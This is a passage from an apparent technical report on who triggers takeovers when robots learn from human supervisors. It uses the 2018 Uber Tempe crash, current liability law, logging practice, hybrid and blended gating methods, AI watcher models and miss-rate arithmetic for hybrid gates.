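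Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. Designers raise a robot gate's threshold out of the same concern. If the alert counts as a takeover request, it came far too late to use, so Vasquez was the only gate that could have worked. She was also in control at impact, because she had turned the wheel just before it.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

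Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely checked the video and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not recognized the risk of complacency or developed effective ways to control it.

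The car had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to make the two systems compatible.

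Vasquez seems to meet all three conditions. She could have taken over at any moment, she had a clear line of sight for more than five seconds, and she would have known about the danger if she had looked. But Uber meets them too, over months rather than seconds. It knew that operators used their phones, it had the recordings, and it removed the second person who might have noticed. The NTSB lists Uber's oversight among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

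### How the criminal cases ended

The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors made their own decisions.

Maricopa County, where the crash took place, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighboring prosecutor. In a letter dated March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the office gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Fortune*.

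Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on another. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending her out alone, but the prosecutor replied that she had only one job.

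The outcome fits Elish's pattern because the only person convicted of a crime sat nearest the controls. It fits less well because Vasquez had much more control than someone in a crumple zone usually has, and she broke a clear rule. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when such a car fails. That argument is hard to make for a supervisor who had five seconds and was looking away, but it would be a strong defense for one whom a robot gate had directed to another task.

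### What current law assigns

In 2018, 17 days before the crash, Arizona's governor signed an order requiring any company testing an empty car to state in writing that the car could reach a safe condition by itself after a failure. Companies that kept an operator in the car did not have to submit a statement.

In the European Union, the AI Act assigns duties to both the provider of a high-risk system and the organization using it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and stop it. The organization must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act places no separate duty on an employee who supervises the system.

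These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The Act also exempts most research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A robot may therefore fall outside these rules while it learns in a closed laboratory but come under them when it learns in a customer's warehouse.

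The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm from defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, and an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. Manufacturers keep some defenses, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive makes Matthias's argument much weaker in practice, since a victim's claim no longer depends on showing that someone foresaw the behavior. It does little for an employer whose own equipment breaks, because it excludes property used only for work.

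The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 clearly divides responsibility between the company behind a self-driving car and the person in the driver's seat. A company must take responsibility for each vehicle that the government authorizes as self-driving. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat, or "user-in-charge," is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car issues a "transition demand," the person has a set period to take over, and the immunity ends when that period does. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

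That immunity depends on authorization, so it would not protect a safety driver in a car still under test, and it covers only road vehicles. No court appears to have ruled on a failure by a robot that was learning from takeovers, and no regulator appears to have published guidance on such failures. For now, general negligence, workplace safety and product law would have to apply, and the Tempe case is the closest factual precedent.

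### Records that make an assignment possible

The logs used to compare supervisor effort record who controlled the robot and when. Working out who should answer for a failure also requires information about what people could see and what others had decided beforehand.

| Record | Human-gated | Robot-gated |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor could see | Their position or video feed, with any delay | The screen at the moment of the request, and any other task they had |
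| Requests | Any alert the robot gave | Every request, when the supervisor saw it, and whether they accepted, dismissed or missed it |
| The rule for stepping in | The written instructions in force that day | The thresholds, the setting and data that produced them, and who approved them |
| Staffing | Hours on shift, breaks and robots per person | Robots per person, and the queue at the time |
| The learner | Its version, and the date of its last retraining | The same, for the gate as well |

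A robot-gated system should log the gate's score at every step, even when the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, nobody can tell afterwards whether the scores showed no sign of trouble or whether a lower threshold would have caught the failure. Supervisors should also record why they dismiss a request, even if they only press one of three buttons, because a long run of requests marked "not needed" suggests a problem with the threshold as much as with the supervisor.

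The robot's camera is a poor guide to what a supervisor on the spot could see. In the Tempe video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. When police returned at the same hour with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. A remote supervisor, however, has only the video feed, so the team needs to keep it as it appeared on their screen.

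Managers should also record their checks on supervisors, including the ones that find nothing wrong. Uber told investigators that its managers checked driver videos at random, but it had kept notes only when they found an infraction, so it could not show how often anyone had looked.

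## Letting both the human and the robot start a takeover

*Hybrid gating* combines human and robot gates so that a watching supervisor can catch errors the robot makes with high confidence, and the robot can alert a supervisor whose attention has drifted. In some designs, either one can start a takeover at any time. In others, one gate runs the early training and the other replaces it later. How well hybrid gating works depends heavily on whether people keep watching once they know the robot can alert them.

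### Confidence-Based Autonomy

The oldest example is Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot asks for help when its confidence is low and the teacher can also correct it without being asked.

One measure of confidence was the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one. A state counted as unfamiliar if that distance was more than three times the average distance between neighboring recorded states. If recorded states lie 0.2 apart on average, for example, the limit is 0.6. Cai and colleagues object that such measures work poorly when the robot's observations have many dimensions, as camera images do.

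Each way of starting a takeover can catch failures that the other misses. The teacher can step in when the robot confidently makes a mistake in a familiar state, and the robot requests help when it reaches a state far from all its training data, even if the teacher has looked away.

Kelly and colleagues describe Confidence-Based Autonomy as the approach most similar to HG-DAgger, but they deliberately left the robot's requests for a takeover out of HG-DAgger. They argue that a robot that can ask whenever its confidence drops will switch control back and forth, much as DAgger does at random, and that this disturbs the driver and degrades the labels. They did not test this directly.

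The objection is strongest against gates that interrupt often and briefly. On the peg task, takeovers averaged about 5 supervisor actions under SafeDAgger and about 50 under ThriftyDAgger, compared with about 14 under HG-DAgger, where the supervisor decided when to take over and hand back control. A robot that rarely requests help and keeps the supervisor in control until the recovery is clear therefore gives longer stretches of control than people chose. A hybrid design could let only the supervisor hand control back, so that the robot can't interrupt a takeover. Responding to a request should also take less effort in a hybrid than in a purely robot-gated design, because a supervisor who is already watching doesn't have to work out what is happening.

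### One gate first, then the other

AIM uses a human gate for its first run or two, then switches to a robot gate trained on those takeovers. The supervisor has to watch only at the start, when the learner is weak and fails often. People detect frequent failures better than rare ones.

AIM never switches back to the human gate, however. Once the robot gate is in use, the supervisor's actions enter the training data only during takeovers that the robot requested. If the gate scores some kind of mistake too low, the supervisor never sees or corrects it. The score may still rise if high values spread from similar states, but this isn't guaranteed. A designer could bring the human gate back for, say, one run in twenty and check whether the supervisor steps in when the robot would not have requested a takeover. ASkDAgger's random requests serve a similar purpose with less monitoring.

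HG-DAgger's doubt threshold could also act as a second gate, but only after training. Kelly and colleagues proposed using it to switch to a more cautious controller rather than to a person. They tested whether it separated open road from places that were off the road or inside another car, using 40 random obstacle layouts. It came close to the best possible threshold on every measure they used.

A team could use the same threshold to call a supervisor, but this test does not show whether the call would come in time. Kelly and colleagues note that a car can still be on open road when it can no longer avoid a collision. A gate that calls a person has to fire well before that point. The threshold would also become outdated if the learner kept training after human gating ended, because each retraining changes how much the ensemble disagrees.

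### Adding requests to a human gate

Jiang and colleagues came close to testing hybrid gating directly in their outdoor exploration study. The 20 participants could place a waypoint for the robot at any time in all three conditions, so the condition without alerts was human-gated and the two with alerts were hybrids.

The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10 seconds. For the learned rule, a network was trained on logs of 134 simulated runs. Training rewarded alerts that led to useful help and penalized alerts after which the robot recovered by itself. The network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

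The robot explored about 19% more ground with learned alerts than without alerts, and about 14% more than with the fixed rule, which sent more alerts. Both differences were statistically significant. The table lists the averages not reported earlier. Workload is the TLX questionnaire score, and recovery time is the time from an alert until the robot is exploring effectively again.

| Condition | Workload | Trust in the robot | Recovery time |
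|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 51.5 | 3.35 | – |
| Fixed rule | 43.8 | 3.73 | 14.0 s |
| Learned rule | 39.5 | 3.48 | 11.0 s |

Participants reported significantly less workload with the learned alerts than in either of the other conditions. The differences in trust could easily be due to chance, and so could the three seconds saved in recovery time (p = 0.056), since individual times varied by 10 to 12 seconds around the average. In simulated trials, where help always came immediately, learned alerts cut recovery time from 71 to 29 seconds with expert-like operators. Real people's uneven response times may have hidden part of that advantage in the study with participants.

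These results favor the hybrid for a supervisor who also has other work, as everyone in the study did. Participants said that alerts reduced their need to monitor the robot continuously. That probably explains some of the drop in workload, but it can also lead people to rely on alerts. The study measured only what happened after alerts, so it does not show whether participants became worse at noticing trouble when no alert came.

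A similar design for remotely driven robots, called *mixed-initiative* control, lets both the operator and the robot's software change who drives, whereas *human-initiative* control leaves that choice to the operator. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) compared the two in a simulated search-and-rescue course, with ten people using each.

Every participant drove the course five times. They could steer with a joystick or click a point on a map and let the robot drive itself there. At one point in each run, noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds. At another, the operator had 30 seconds to judge whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. The mixed-initiative software compared the robot's progress with what a competent driver would achieve and could switch control when the robot fell behind. Its switching rule was based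 on the choices of earlier operators.

On the fifth run, the human-initiative group took 280 seconds on average and the mixed-initiative group took 282. Both groups averaged 0.1 collisions. Their workload scores were 31.0 and 37.5 respectively, a difference that was not significant with so few people. The two designs may have performed alike partly because the software rarely started a switch, averaging 1.3 per run at first and 0.6 by the fifth.

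Chiou and colleagues also suggest that the mixed-initiative group learned to leave switching to the software. The group changed control 3.7 times in the fifth run, down from 6.0 in the first. They also solved 8.5 shape puzzles, up from 6.6 in a baseline test without driving. This evidence is thin because the software did little switching, and because the group's baseline was well below the other group's 9.0, so its members may have been catching up.

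Neither study trained a robot by imitation. Only the switching rule was learned from people, and the robots drove no better at the end than at the start. The studies are therefore evidence about attention and teamwork, and they don't show whether a hybrid collects better training data than human gating or robot gating alone.

### Blending instead of switching

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, replace the switch between learner and supervisor with a mixture of the two. While the supervisor is correcting the robot, it executes

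**(1 − α) · supervisor's action + α · learner's action**

where α is the learner's share, between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues' copilot mode also combined the two actions, but with a fixed rule. BlenDAgger recomputes α at every step from three quantities:

- the similarity between the direction the supervisor is pushing and the direction the learner wants to go, where 1 is the same direction and −1 the opposite
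- the learner's confidence, from 0 to 1, which falls as the camera view and other inputs become less like the training data
- M, which is how hard the supervisor is pushing, from 0 to 1

The software passes the similarity and the confidence through the same S-shaped function and multiplies the results:

**f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))**

**α = f(similarity) · f(confidence)**

The table works this out for invented values.

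| Supervisor's correction | Similarity | Confidence | M | Learner's share α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, in the learner's direction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64% |
| Firmer, in the same direction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Gentle, in an unfamiliar scene | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Gentle, at right angles to the learner | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | under 1% |

The software averages each new value with the previous one, so control shifts over a few steps. It also computes separate shares of control for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a supervisor can correct the gripper's height while the learner keeps steering it sideways.

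With BlenDAgger, the person still decides when to correct the robot. The method changes what happens during a takeover, but it doesn't address failures that the supervisor never notices. This report therefore treats the start of a takeover as human-gated, although Smith and colleagues describe the method as ungated.

They compared it with HG-DAgger over five rounds of corrections, which two of the researchers supplied. The table gives the share of test runs that each final policy completed without help.

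| Task | Setting | Test runs | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds | Real arm | 20 | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard | Real arm | 20 | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee | Simulation | 100 | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave | Simulation | 100 | 5% | 12% |
| Picking and placing | Simulation | 100 | about 90% | about 90% |

The gains may come from smoother data. The robot's motion changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of corrections, and the corrected motion stayed closer to what the learner already knew. ROVE's and ByteDance's operators ran into the same problem with jolts. For the learner, blending at all seems to matter more than the exact formula. With α fixed at 0.5, the coffee policy reached 15% after three rounds, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger and 27% for the full method. The formula mattered much more to the supervisor. The robot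 took a median of 0.2 seconds to follow a correction closely under the full formula, compared with 1.15 seconds with α fixed at 0.5.

Smith and colleagues then recruited people with little robot experience and analyzed data from 14 of them. Each person used both methods to correct a real arm on one of the two tasks in a two-hour session. With BlenDAgger, they finished successful runs faster and spent fewer steps correcting. Their workload ratings were inconclusive, and they did not perceive the robot's motion as smoother.

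The policies trained on these people's corrections did better with BlenDAgger than with HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons. On almond scooping, training on HG-DAgger's corrections reduced the policy's complete successes to zero. Both methods improved the policies much less with novices' corrections than with the researchers', so blending seems to reduce the effect of clumsy corrections without removing it.

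Blending makes it harder to tell afterwards who caused an accident. The learner supplied 57% of the motion on average while novices were correcting the robot, so recording only "supervisor in control" would be misleading. The log needs to store the supervisor's command, the learner's command and the value of α at every step.

### A second AI model as the watcher

Watching is the main burden of human gating, so some researchers give that job to another AI model. This model counts here as a robot gate because no person has to watch, but it is separate from the learner and judges the task independently.

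Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, built a system of this kind called RoboHarness-Zero. A vision-language-action model moves a simulated robot, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra checks its progress about every eight seconds. If the current step of the task has stalled, GPT-6 Astra first rewords the instruction. After two confirmed physical failures, such as missed grasps, it can move the arm for a limited number of steps and then hand back control. The vision-language-action model does not train on any of this.

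Across 200 kitchen scenes, the robot alone succeeded in 115 (57.5%) and the supervised robot in 141 (70.5%). The watcher rescued 37 of the 85 failures but lost 11 of the original successes. A watcher helps only if its rescues outnumber its losses:

**change in success rate = (1 − b) · s − b · (1 − r)**

Here b is the robot's success rate alone, s is the share of its failures that the watcher rescues, and r is the share of its successes that still succeed with the watcher present. With b = 0.575, s = 0.435 and r = 0.904, the watcher raises the success rate by 13 percentage points. The gain from rescues shrinks as the robot improves. For a robot that already succeeds 95% of the time, the same rescue rate would add about two successes per hundred runs, so the watcher would lower the success rate if it spoiled more than two of the 95 runs that would have succeeded without it. The formula also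 holds for human supervisors, although people rarely measure how many good runs these supervisors spoil.

The watcher's effect was smaller than the 37 rescues suggest, because robots often succeed on a second attempt. Shen and colleagues ran the same scenes without the watcher, using software that only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. This version solved 17 of the 85 failed scenes and failed 19 of the 115 that had succeeded, for a total of 113 successes. It reproduced 15 of the 37 rescues, so the other 22 probably needed the watcher. All 11 scenes lost with the watcher also failed in this run, so the watcher may not have caused those losses.

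The watcher detected trouble much more often than it could fix it. In 48 scenes the robot failed both with and without supervision, and the watcher intervened in 46 of them. Runs succeeded 20 times out of 65 when the watcher took control of the arm and 19 times out of 31 when it only reworded the instruction, though takeovers generally followed harder failures. Waiting for the model's answers took up 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause during these waits, but a physical robot may not be able to, for example if it is holding a full cup.

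Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tried a similar arrangement for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, but found no clear benefit. One AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched video from the robot's three cameras at one frame per second. When progress stopped, it described how to recover, and GPT-6 Astra took control for up to 900 actions, or 30 seconds, at most three times per episode.

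The watcher could not recognize a robot repeating the same failed grasp from a ten-second view, so Larchenko and colleagues lengthened the view to 30 seconds. On one task, two supervised runs met 67% of the goal conditions on average, compared with 17% for the robot alone, but in one of those two runs Astra never acted. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, the watcher also received notes on the robot's earlier failures, but all eight runs still scored zero. After each recovery, control went back to a policy that could not perform the precise step. The team did not submit this system. Its submission instead had Astra control the robot for the whole episode on 14 difficult tasks, with no gate.

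The same project provides a little evidence on whether an AI model could supply the corrections that a learner trains on. Astra solved every short recovery task the team gave it, but the team had no time to train on the results. They did train on 70 human corrections, and the score on one coffee-making task rose from 0.267 to 0.367, which could be chance.

Both projects suggest that a second model can decide when a takeover should start before it can supply the corrections itself. A natural next step is to have the model monitor the robot and call a person to take over, as Reward-DAgger does with a model that only estimates progress.

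### How many failures slip past both

In an invented example, a supervisor watching without a robot gate misses 20% of the robot's failures, and a robot gate alone misses 30%. If the supervisor answers every request in time, a hybrid misses a failure only when the robot doesn't ask for help and the supervisor doesn't notice the failure.

Out of 100 failures, the robot asks for help in 70. If the supervisor notices the remaining 30 as reliably as any other failures, they miss 20% of them, which is 6. The hybrid then misses 6% of failures, compared with 30% for the robot gate alone and 20% for the human gate alone.

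This multiplication assumes that the two gates' misses are independent, and the supervisor can break that assumption just by knowing about the gate. Suppose they come to treat the robot's silence as a sign that all is well, and now miss 60% of the failures for which no request comes. The hybrid misses 60% of 30, or 18%. If r is the robot gate's miss rate and h′ is the supervisor's miss rate when no request comes, then

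**share missed by the hybrid = r · h′**

| Supervisor's miss rate when no request comes | Failures the hybrid misses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% |

The supervisor alone missed 20%, so the hybrid misses more than the human gate when h′ exceeds 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%. The hybrid can never miss more than the robot gate's 30%, because at worst the supervisor catches nothing the robot gate missed.

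The break-even point depends on how many failures the supervisor would miss without the gate. If a distracted supervisor would miss 50% alone, the hybrid is better no matter how much they rely on the gate, because the hybrid misses at most 30%. Reliance is therefore a risk mainly when an attentive supervisor has a mediocre gate. This may be why alerts helped so clearly in the exploration study, where every participant was busy with a second task.

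Misses can also overlap without any reliance. Both the robot gate and the supervisor may miss a slow failure if the robot looks competent, and a remote supervisor who sees only the robot's camera feed can't see anything outside the camera's view either. The invented 200-run test described earlier would reveal this overlap because both gates judge the same 40 failures. The supervisor failed to rescue 12 and the robot gate 13. If their misses were independent, about 4 failures would escape both. The team can count the actual number, which could be anything from 0 to 12.

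That count is a best case because the supervisor in the test never heard a request. To measure reliance, the team has to repeat the test with requests switched on, after the supervisor has had several sessions to get used to them. Only the silent failures count toward the estimate, and there are few of them. If 12 of 40 failures are silent and the supervisor misses 7 of them, the estimate of h′ is 58%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 32% and 81%, a range that includes the break-even point.

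In a setting where failures do little harm, the team can collect more data by suppressing some valid requests and recording whether the supervisor steps in anyway. The failures that the gate detects are probably more obvious than those it misses, so this method will tend to overestimate how often the supervisor catches the missed ones.

### Who keeps watching when both can ask

The 6% miss rate requires a supervisor who watches as carefully as if the robot could not ask for help. A hybrid that achieves it therefore saves no watching time compared with a human gate, but it does add a reminder when attention lapses. If the supervisor is allowed to do other work, h′ approaches 100% and the design is in effect a robot gate.

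A compromise is to have the supervisor watch only during some periods. The supervisor might watch every run after the learner is retrained, when it may make new mistakes, and rely on its requests for help once the team has checked the new version. Keeping the watching sessions short also limits the loss of vigilance.

When both stay silent and the robot fails, the answer to who is responsible depends on what the supervisor was supposed to be doing.

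| Supervisor's assignment | Who has to answer for a silent failure |
|---|---|
| Watch throughout, and treat requests as a reminder | The supervisor, if the failure was visible and slow enough to stop, and whoever kept the design in use if tests had shown that people stopped watching |
| Do other work, but step in on noticing something | Whoever approved the gate, its threshold and the other work |
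| Stay on call while a second AI model watches | Whoever chose that model and decided how often it checks the robot |

The second assignment is the most likely to produce an unfair result. The supervisor had the controls and the authority to step in, so they look responsible afterwards, even though the design gave them no reason to watch. Courts will apply their own rules, but a team can prevent much of the argument by writing down beforehand whether the supervisor must watch. The team should also explain in the instructions what it means when the robot doesn't request help. If the gate misses 30% of failures, supervisors should be told this before their first shift.
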